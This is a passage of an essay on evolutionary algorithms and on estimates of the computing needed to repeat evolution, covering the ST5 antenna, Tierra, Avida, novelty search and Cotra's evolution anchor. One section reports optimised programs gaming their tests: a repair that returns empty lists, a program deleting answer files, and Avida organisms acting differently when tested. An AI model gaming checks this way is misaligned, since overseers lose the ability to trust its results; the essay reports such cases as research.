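The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit into a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. At angles of 40 to 80 degrees from its axis, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions. It had to reflect less than 1% of the transmitter's power.

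Each candidate was a set of instructions for building an antenna. One instruction added a piece of wire of a given length, and others changed the building direction by a given angle. In the first version, the program built one arm this way and made three rotated copies. A simulator then calculated the antenna's performance. The score multiplied a measure of reflected power by two measures of how far the signal fell short, and lower scores were better.

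While the first evolved antenna was being tested, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit. The satellites now also needed a signal at angles close to the antenna's axis, but a symmetrical four-armed antenna sends no signal straight along that axis. The team switched to a single arm, and ruled out branches because branching antennas had proved hard to build accurately.

The team also changed how it scored candidates. In most directions, the new target was 2 decibels above the ideal all-round antenna and the minimum was 0. A candidate at 1 decibel received one penalty point for that direction, and a candidate at −1 received five. The penalties let the search favor better candidates even when all of them were still unacceptable. Within a month, the team had designed and prototyped a new antenna.

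A contractor had earlier designed a conventional antenna for the mission. On a mock-up of the satellite, two conventional antennas achieved 38% efficiency, two evolved ones 93%, and one of each 80%. The evolved design took about three person-months and the conventional one about five. This compares evolution with one human design, not with the best a human could do. People also chose the type of antenna and rewrote the score. But random variation and selection found the lengths and angles, and an engineer would be unlikely to draw the final shape.

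Engineers understand the physics of antennas well enough to test huge numbers of designs by computer without building them. Linden and colleagues expected similar successes wherever engineers have fast and accurate simulators. Nobody has an equally fast and reliable test of whether a design is a step towards general intelligence.

### Old algorithms under animal names

Evolutionary algorithms are metaheuristics, general methods for finding good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. *Beyond metaphors* (Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo, 2026) describes metaheuristics as the method of choice for complex practical problems when exact methods are inadequate. They suit problems where a computer can score a candidate solution but cannot calculate how to improve it, as with the ST5 antenna. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) describes CMA-ES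 as the most popular and efficient evolution strategy.

Evolutionary algorithms are usually a poor choice when the gradient is available, because gradient descent then needs far fewer trials. They also can't prove that an answer is the best, which exact methods can do for many scheduling and routing problems. If each test takes days, it is often better to choose the few tests using a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested candidates.

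The literature makes it hard to tell how much the methods have improved. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues count more than 500 published algorithms named after animals or other metaphors, and Campelo and Aranha's *Lessons from the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary* lists inspirations that include zombies, reincarnation and volleyball. Many of these algorithms contain little that is new. The grey wolf optimiser sorts its candidate solutions into "alpha", "beta" and "delta" wolves, but in essence it moves them towards the average position of the best ones, much as an older method called particle swarm optimisation does. Cuckoo search is mostly an evolution strategy. Another algorithm is based on the spread of species between islands, and its inventors later showed that it was a generalised genetic algorithm.

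Others reached the same conclusion. *Loop-Extrusion Linkage* (2026) attributes most of the growth in new names to rebranding, and *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics* (2026) proposes a way to detect it. *A survey on pioneering metaheuristic algorithms between 2019 and 2024* (2025) is more favourable and picks out 23 new algorithms as influential. Its criteria include novel mechanisms and citations, but citations are weak evidence of originality because several of the rebranded algorithms are also highly cited.

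Published test results are not much better evidence. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues complain that inventors often compare a new algorithm with outdated or badly tuned ones on easy problems. Many standard test problems also have their best answer at the centre of the search range, which favours any algorithm biased towards the centre. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues want people to stop inventing algorithms by hand and let software assemble and tune them from known components.

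### Tierra and Sims's virtual creatures

All these methods need somebody to write a fitness function. The ecologist Thomas Ray built a system without one, called Tierra, and described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). Programs in Tierra copy themselves in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make many errors. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so selection happens without anyone scoring them.

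Ray wrote the first program by hand. It had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. Copying errors flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one copy in 12 to 31 contained an error. Because the language had 32 instructions of five bits each, a flipped bit always gave another valid instruction.

Parasites soon evolved, one of them only 45 instructions long. They had no copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead. They could do this because a jump in Tierra goes to the nearest matching pattern of instructions, which may be in another program. Some hosts then became immune, and some parasites got round the immunity. "Hyper-parasites" also evolved. They took over the processor time of any parasite that used their code, and drove the parasites to extinction. The University of Delaware magazine Messenger reported that the smallest program to evolve had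 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

Ray designed none of these relationships, so their variety is evidence of what selection can do without a designer's goal. However, the programs all evolved ways to copy themselves with less work or by using the work of other programs. Nothing in Tierra rewarded a program for learning about anything outside the memory.

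Karl Sims used more complex bodies but kept the fitness function. In 1994 he evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, together with the networks that controlled them. A typical population had 300 creatures, and a fifth survived each generation. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a 32-processor computer. Some creatures swam like snakes, some crawled or hopped, and others followed a moving light. Sims measured speed, height or success at following a light, usually in separate runs, so selection for swimming did not favour any other skill. He suggested that competition between creatures might lead to more complex behaviour.

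### Avida and the value of simpler functions

According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. It is also a world of self-copying programs, but a program that performs a computation can earn extra processor time and so copy itself faster. Richard Lenski, who runs the long experiment with bacteria, used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve.

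*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reported on the evolution of EQU, a function that compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a one wherever they agree. A program received no reward for an output with even one wrong bit. The only logical operation built into the programs' language was NAND, which outputs a zero if both inputs are ones and a one otherwise, so programs had to build every other logical function from it.

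| Functions | Fewest NAND operations needed | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

Each population had 3,600 programs and started with copies of an ancestor that could only copy itself. The runs lasted about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's copying speed. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations where all nine functions were rewarded, but in none of the 50 where only EQU was rewarded, even though the EQU-only populations produced more programs on average, about 21 million each against 12 million.

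The populations needed some useful steps to evolve EQU, but many routes were possible and no particular simpler function was essential. When the experimenters removed the reward for one or two simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

Lenski and colleagues traced every step of one route to EQU. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs carried the exact combination of instructions that resulted, and one of them produced the mutation that completed EQU. Undoing the harmful mutation after EQU had evolved made EQU disappear. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation in the step before.

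This is strong evidence that blind mutation can build a function from dozens of interacting instructions, and that rewarding only the final result can fail completely. Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that Darwin's theory requires such useful intermediates. That is a good answer in biology, but someone trying to evolve a general intelligence would still have to provide the intermediate rewards. Moravec's sequence of animals suggests some possible stages, but not how to score progress from one to the next.

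### Why artificial worlds level off

An Avida program that performs all nine functions earns nothing more by learning a tenth. Tierra programs can get shorter and faster, but they still need some instructions to copy themselves. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. It lists proposed requirements for avoiding this, including a very large range of possible states, interactions between species, and organisation at several levels. In nature, cells joined to form animals and some animals formed societies, which gave selection new kinds of individual to act on.

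Competition can keep creating new problems. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports that evolving alongside parasites made Avida programs more complex. But arms races can also stall, and Lehman and Stanley describe three ways this happens. Both sides may get stuck on mediocre strategies, or they may cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Or one side may get so far ahead that all its opponents lose equally badly, so selection has no basis for favoring the better ones.

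Some recent work reports growth that doesn't level off. In the simulations of *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025), technologies become more complex until some runs exceed the program's upper limit of 10,000. This happens only under certain conditions, such as having enough resources to find and adopt improvements. The model also represents complexity only as a number and doesn't build any working technology. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) uses simple models in which a scrambling formula assigns a fitness score to groups of any size. There are always larger groups to try, so the range of possible scores never runs out, but a high score doesn't mean a group can do anything useful.

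*TerraLingua* (2026) reports open-ended development among language-model agents that have no set objective. The agents start with a great deal of human knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that a population could develop their abilities from scratch. *Genesis* (2026) tests which parts of an evolving system keep it going when it has no fitness function. It says nobody had studied this question empirically, although Tierra ran without a fitness function 35 years earlier.

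These results are hard to compare because researchers still don't fully agree on what open-ended evolution means (*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, 2025). None of these worlds has evolved an animal's range of abilities from simple beginnings, let alone a person's.

### Novelty search and Turing's experimenter

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley think the fitness function is often the obstacle. Their method, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. They tested it in a maze with a simulated robot controlled by a small evolved neural network. The usual fitness function rewarded the robot for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line. Novelty search rewarded it for finishing far from where other robots had finished. Another set of runs selected candidates at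 random.

| Maze | Runs solved with novelty | Runs solved with distance to goal | Runs solved with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the usual method of rewarding closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, and a robot must move away from the goal to reach it. Rewarding closeness there favours robots stuck in the dead ends over robots that have started on the right path, so it did no better than chance.

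This is an objection to Turing's claim that an experimenter can judge candidates faster than survival does. An experimenter who keeps only the child machines that seem most intelligent may throw away the ones whose descendants would have done best. Likewise, a judge who discarded every Avida program that had just lost half its fitness would have blocked the route to EQU that went through the harmful step. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the problem gets worse with more ambitious goals, because early progress towards them is harder to recognise.

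One reply is that straight-line distance is a poor measure of progress. Someone with a map of the maze could measure distance along the corridors instead, and dead ends would no longer score well. But nobody has a map of the route to general intelligence, so this reply is more convincing for mazes than for Turing's project.

Novelty search also depends on human judgment. Lehman and Stanley chose to measure novelty by the robot's final position, and the maze's outer walls limited the possible positions. With two walls removed, robots could score as novel just by wandering off into empty space, and the method nearly always failed. There are far more useless ways for a machine to behave than for a robot to move through a maze, so a search for an intelligent machine would need some way to tell which differences in behaviour matter.

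People may be able to provide this without setting a fixed target. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley set some of these pictures as targets for the same algorithm, which mostly failed to evolve them again. The visitors had succeeded because they could change their minds about what looked promising. Turing's experimenter could do this too, so the maze results are much stronger evidence against a fixed automatic score than against a person who keeps watching and reconsidering.

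### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Someone also has to watch because a candidate can score highly without doing what the experimenter wanted. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 accounts of surprising results from researchers. They chose the best from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how often such results occur, but they believe mistaken fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise.

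When Sims first rewarded creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, he got tall, rigid ones that fell over, so he had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed. In another project, an evolutionary algorithm designed a lens system that met its formal specifications and scored twice as well as earlier designs, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, was used on a program that sorted lists. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg's repaired version passed by always returning an empty list. In another experiment, a test scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and every program then got a perfect score.

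One experiment on evolving the ability to learn is directly relevant to Turing's child machine. Researchers wanted to evolve networks that learn which foods are poisonous, and changed the poisonous items every generation so that networks couldn't inherit the answer. Networks evolved that scored well but ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. The networks had to learn which items were poisonous once the experimenters randomised the order.

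Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant separately and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speed in the main population rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main world. Programs evolved to perform the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test and copying faster afterwards. He finally solved this by measuring copying speed in the main population and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

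## How much computing it would take to repeat evolution

Tierra, Avida and the other artificial worlds had tiny populations compared with nature. Lenski's Avida populations had 3,600 programs each, while the Earth has about 10^19 insects. Blind evolution might therefore work with enough computing. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) estimated how much it would need. They also asked whether the history of life on Earth is a fair guide, since intelligence may have evolved here by luck.

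### Two arguments from the same history

The philosopher David Chalmers put the evolutionary argument briefly in 2010. Evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long. Shulman and Bostrom considered two versions of this argument. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
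2. If so, producing it was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

They call the other the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It shares the first two premises, but its other premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the selection that mattered. The conclusion is that running evolutionary algorithms on these computers would produce human-level intelligence.

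Intelligence is "not hard" to evolve if a smooth path leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop such brains. If it is hard, evolution needs extraordinary luck, and perhaps only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops them.

Moravec's comparison with birds and aeroplanes belongs to the argument from problem difficulty, which allows engineers to use any method. That argument is weakest in moving from what evolution did to what engineers can do. Shulman and Bostrom note that confidence in engineers needs evidence other than evolution. Someone with enough confidence in them wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, because engineers that capable could solve problems that evolution could not. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is easier to check because it depends on a quantity of computing.

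### Neurons, years and operations

Scoring a candidate mind would take a lot of computing, because the mind has to develop, learn and act before anyone can tell how good it is. Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimated how much computing it would take to simulate the nervous systems of all the animals in evolutionary history. They left out the earlier evolution of cells because a computer runs on electricity, so programmers don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell.

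They assumed that each of the 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 100,000, which makes 10^24 neurons in total. They then multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the result, since all the humans alive at any time before farming had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

The total of 10^25 is deliberately high. Most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons, and the allowance for other animals also looks generous. *How many neurons are there?* (Ray, 2017) estimates that the world's fish have between 4 × 10^22 and 1.4 × 10^23 neurons, and gives much lower figures for copepods, birds and wild mammals. But a factor of ten matters little, because the computing power needed to simulate one neuron is far more uncertain.

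To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life. The speed it needs is

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron = 10^34 × FLOP/s per neuron

The last column of the table multiplies this speed by the 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
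| groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| many separate parts in each neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top is consistent with their inputs, but the bottom is 1,000 times too low. They say the most abstract models need 100 to 1,000 times less computing than a simple neuron. Dividing 10^34 by 1,000 gives 10^31, so they may have applied this reduction without first multiplying by the simple neuron's 1,000 FLOP/s.

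The slip makes their conclusion look weaker than it is. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that pace would multiply computing power by about 10^15, just about reaching 10^31 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years, and 10^44 nearly 190.

### What a designer could leave out

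A programmer trying to repeat evolution could save computing by avoiding several kinds of waste found in nature. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence and often worked against it, because a better brain uses energy and takes longer to mature. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. The programmer could also set tests that get gradually harder, much as rewards for simpler functions helped Avida's programs evolve EQU.

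Shulman and Bostrom thought these savings would reduce the computing needed by many orders of magnitude, but they had no basis for saying whether that meant 5, 10 or 25. Some savings are easy to calculate in isolation. If an hour's test reveals as much about a candidate as a year of life, the computing needed falls by a factor of almost 9,000. But nobody knows whether an hour would be enough to recognise a slightly better mind, or what share of past selection favoured intelligence.

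The earlier limit of about one bit per candidate tested doesn't rule out a saving of 25 orders of magnitude. By Kimura's estimate, higher animals have accumulated about 10^8 bits since the Cambrian, so an ideal search might need only about 10^8 tests. By comparison, Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. The limit doesn't show that any real search could come close to the ideal.

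If the computation can be cut by a factor of 10^5 and neurons must be simulated in detail, a one-year run still needs 10^39 FLOP/s. If it can be cut by a factor of 10^25 and abstract neurons are good enough, the run needs 10^9 FLOP/s, which a cheap phone can manage. This range is too wide to support the claim that computers will soon be fast enough. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that such reductions would make the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeed.

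### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when transformative AI would become affordable. She defined this as software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She compared the cost of training it with six biological quantities, which she called anchors. The largest was all the computation in animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation:

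10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The typical animal here is a nematode, a tiny worm. Cotra estimated that today's seven billion humans together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes' 10^25. But there were far fewer people for most of the past, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same.

Her total is close to the lowest one in the table above because two differences in method almost cancel. She counted about a thirtieth as many neurons as Shulman and Bostrom, since the best-studied nematode has 302, but she allowed about 33 FLOP/s for each neuron, compared with one in their most abstract model.

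Ege Erdil tried to set a limit from energy instead, as *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) explains. He divided the energy the Earth receives from the Sun in a year by the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit, which gives 10^47 erasures a year. He then reduced this by a factor of about 10^11, because living things are far less efficient than the physical limit and most sunlight does not drive evolution, and arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a human brain, which gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and then with that of a whole human body, which gave 2 × 10^40. Both results are close to Cotra's figure, but Erdil's corrections are guesses that could together be off by a factor of 100 or more, so the agreement isn't strong confirmation.

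The amount of computing also depends heavily on the starting point. *Simplified bio anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP for the evolution of mammals and 10^35 to 10^39 FLOP for the evolution of *Homo sapiens*. Engineers who already had a machine like an early human would therefore need about a ten-thousandth of the computing they would need if they started with something like an early mammal.

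### The computers of 2026

The largest training run known to the research institute Epoch AI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Newer models may have used more, but developers seldom publish the figure. Cotra's evolution anchor is 200 trillion times as large. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would take another 20 years to reach Cotra's figure.

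The world's entire stock of AI chips would not be enough either. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) estimates that stock as equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second when training a neural network.

| | FLOP/s | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2012 | 10^16 | 3 × 10^23 |
| All AI chips, May 2026 | 2 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^29 |
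| Cotra's evolution anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, lowest | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, highest | 10^44 | 3 × 10^51 |

At full capacity, those chips would take 160 billion years to perform 10^41 operations, more than ten times the age of the universe. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued, it would be possible to perform 10^41 operations in one year after about 27 years.

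It can't continue that long without much more efficient chips. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. On this hardware, performing 10^41 operations in a year would take about 25,000 times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Without large savings, spending more on today's technology would not be enough to repeat evolution.

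### The cost of a world to live in

All these totals cover only brains. Sempere objected that neurons respond to what happens around an animal, so the computer has to simulate the animal's surroundings too. A program that learns Go by playing, for example, needs a board. He didn't know how rich a world would have to be to produce intelligence, and his examples ranged from the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a planet with a detailed atmosphere.

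Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that a billion years of computation would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP on the hardware that runs Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP on a computer built to simulate the atmosphere. Both are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP, but a single game of Minecraft is too small to contain 10^21 worms.

A commenter on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* calculated how much computing would be available to simulate a larger world. If the environment used 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, less than half of what Cotra allowed for the brains, each 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface would get almost 10^12 FLOP/s, about the power of a good graphics card. That is only 4,000 FLOP/s per worm. Giving every worm 10^11 FLOP/s would raise the total computation to 10^48 FLOP.

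Simulating everything down to the atoms would take far more computing. Ahuja and Schmidt report that *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* estimates about 10^60 FLOP, assuming one operation per second for each atom. They consider this too low because atoms interact.

Cotra expected that simulating the environment would take little computing. It takes almost none if a model learns from text or images, and in video games the game and the program playing it need roughly similar amounts. Shulman and Bostrom argued that the best environment for evolving intelligence is probably quite unlike nature, since a designer could reward abstract reasoning and ignore fast reflexes. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate an environment, but evolution would then run only in real time, so repeating its important stages might take millions of years.

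The replies to the 10^60 figure are persuasive, because there is no good reason to think that intelligence depends on the position of every atom. They are less persuasive about simulated worlds that need little computing. Tierra and Avida were such worlds, and evolution in them levelled off. A simple world in which evolution keeps going may be possible, but nobody has built one.

### Yudkowsky's objection to biological totals

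The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, he argued that progress depends on new kinds of algorithm, and that the algorithms behind transformative AI will look nothing like those of 2020. The amount of computing evolution used would then be a poor guide to how much a machine that works differently would need. Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* compares Cotra's method to a Victorian scientist who tries to predict space travel from the growth of ships, and waits for one as large as the moon.

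Yudkowsky suggested that the amount of computing needed for training lies somewhere between that of evolution and that of a human childhood. At Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, eighteen years comes to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than was used to train Grok 4. The two ends of the range differ by a factor of about 10^17.

Shulman and others replied that better algorithms mostly follow from better hardware. When researchers have more computing, they soon find methods that use it well, so the amount of computing is still a fair basis for a forecast.

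Cotra and Yudkowsky have each been partly right. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) notes that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning, and that AI had improved through more computing and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra expected. But her central forecast of the 2050s came to look too late, as Yudkowsky had expected, by about twenty years. Her main error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient.

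Yudkowsky's objection looks strong when applied to the evolution anchor. By 2026, models trained with a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP were completing tasks that take people hours. These models had the advantage of learning from text written by evolved minds, and gradient descent gets far more from each trial than natural selection does, but they still show that the evolution anchor is not a minimum. Cotra had treated it as a soft upper limit and given it a weight of only 10% in her forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that removing both the highest and the lowest anchors would hardly have changed the result.

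### A bias that every observer shares

Treating the anchor as an upper limit assumes that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Its evolution on Earth does not show this, because observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved (an observation selection effect). Whether intelligence evolves on one planet in ten or one in 10^1000, every observer will find that it evolved on theirs.

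Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who exist, or from some suitable class of them. Under the self-indication assumption, the fact that they exist is also evidence for theories on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom use an imaginary coin toss to compare the two. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of the people created knows all this and wonders how the coin fell. She then learns that her room number is 10 or lower.

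| Rule she follows | Probability of heads before she sees the number | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| self-sampling | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| self-sampling with self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

With self-sampling alone, she starts at even odds. A low number is certain after heads and has a 1% chance after tails, so seeing one favours heads by 100 to 1. If she adds self-indication, she starts out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Seeing a low number then brings her back to even odds.

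Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life. If intelligence is easy to evolve, 100 of them have observers, and if it is hard, only one does. Someone who starts by giving the two cases even odds and uses the self-sampling assumption still gives them even odds, since every observer in either case sees that intelligence evolved. Someone who also accepts the self-indication assumption concludes that intelligence is 100 times as likely to be easy to evolve as to be hard.

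The self-indication assumption therefore supports the evolutionary argument, but perhaps too strongly. If "hard" means that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, the assumption multiplies the odds that intelligence is not hard to evolve by about 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom point out that no biological evidence could outweigh this. Even if the biological evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us has to be certain that it does. Many people will see these results as reasons to doubt the assumption.

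### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Someone who relies on self-sampling alone has to look for evidence in features of the world that observers would not necessarily see. Echolocation, the bat's ability to find its way by sound, is an example, because people could have evolved on a planet without it. Suppose it is equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets with observers have echolocation. Finding it on Earth then makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one.

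Intelligence in animals outside the human line, such as the octopuses and crows that Moravec pointed to, is evidence of the same kind. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the great apes in intelligence. Biologists call the independent origin of similar traits convergent evolution. Coombs and Trestman (2024), in *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, survey complex brains across the animal kingdom. Their working premise was that complex brains arose in three groups: vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and arthropods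 such as insects.

In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possibilities that this evidence doesn't rule out. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm-like ancestor, the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be the hard one, or that ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to build on, through luck that all its descendants share. Eyes show how the last possibility could happen. They evolved many times in very different forms, but all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had.

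Humans have wiped out many species and occupy the niche that a rival toolmaker would need, so the first species as intelligent as humans on any planet might usually be the only one. The lack of a second on Earth may therefore not be evidence that the last step was hard. A crow's brain may also work in a way that could never scale up, much as a chess program can't be extended into a general intelligence. Convergence is therefore good evidence that evolution can get from simple nervous systems to clever animals without great luck, but weak evidence about the steps before and after.

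### What the timing shows

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence is probably rare. In Shulman and Bostrom's version of the argument, evolving intelligence took about 4 billion of the roughly 5.5 billion years for which Earth will be habitable. There is no obvious reason why the time evolution typically takes should be close to a planet's lifetime. If it were much shorter, most observers would have appeared early in their planet's history. If it were much longer, most planets would never have observers, and the few exceptions would be those where evolution happened to finish in time. The second case fits Earth better, because intelligence evolved here late in the planet's habitable period.

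Robin Hanson compared the difficult steps in evolution to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Suppose three locks take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare runs where all three are opened in time, each takes about 15 to 20 minutes. A lock that takes a million years on average would also take about that long in a successful run. The timing of past steps therefore can't show how hard they were, but it gives some evidence of how many there were.

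The chance of getting through *n* hard steps in a time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. Hanson assumed that the Earth has 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it evolves at least as early as it did here is

(4.4/5.5)^*n* = 0.8^*n*

This chance is 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven, about 1% for 20, and two in ten billion for 100. So the path to human intelligence probably included at most a handful of steps that needed great luck. Such steps also tend to be spread out. If there were seven, and the last has only just happened, there is a less than 1% chance that any of the other six happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

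The model assumes that each step has a constant chance of happening and lasts once it has happened. It can also miss dead ends. If the first nervous system to evolve usually keeps better ones from evolving, most planets might get stuck, even though the history of the planets that succeed shows no delay.

Later studies disagree about whether there were any hard steps. In 2021 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates of several major transitions, including the origins of life and of complex cells, and concluded that such transitions would typically take longer than the Earth's lifetime. Daniel Mills and colleagues argued in 2025 that there may have been no hard steps. In their view, humans evolved late because conditions on the Earth's surface, especially oxygen levels, were unsuitable earlier. An innovation may also seem to have evolved only once because the first lineage to have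 it prevented others from evolving it, or because the other lineages with it went extinct.

Hard steps would increase the computing needed to repeat evolution, but if only one planet in 10^20 succeeds, simulating one planet for longer would take far less computing than simulating 10^20 planets. With six hard steps, running a single planet ten times as long multiplies its chance of success by a million, so running it about 2,000 times as long would be enough. Erdil, who used a later model of Hanson's with about six hard steps, estimated the correction as a factor of at most a million, which would raise Cotra's figure to at most 10^47 FLOP. He also thought that the abilities that matter for general intelligence might all have appeared in the last ten million years. In that case no correction is needed, because the lucky steps probably came much earlier, and engineers who start with a working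 computer don't have to repeat the origin of life.

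## Gradient descent against evolution in training neural networks

Developers trained the strongest models of 2026 with gradient descent, using a tiny fraction of the computation that repeating evolution would take. Much of the difference comes from the amount of information gradient descent extracts from each test of a network.

### What one test reveals

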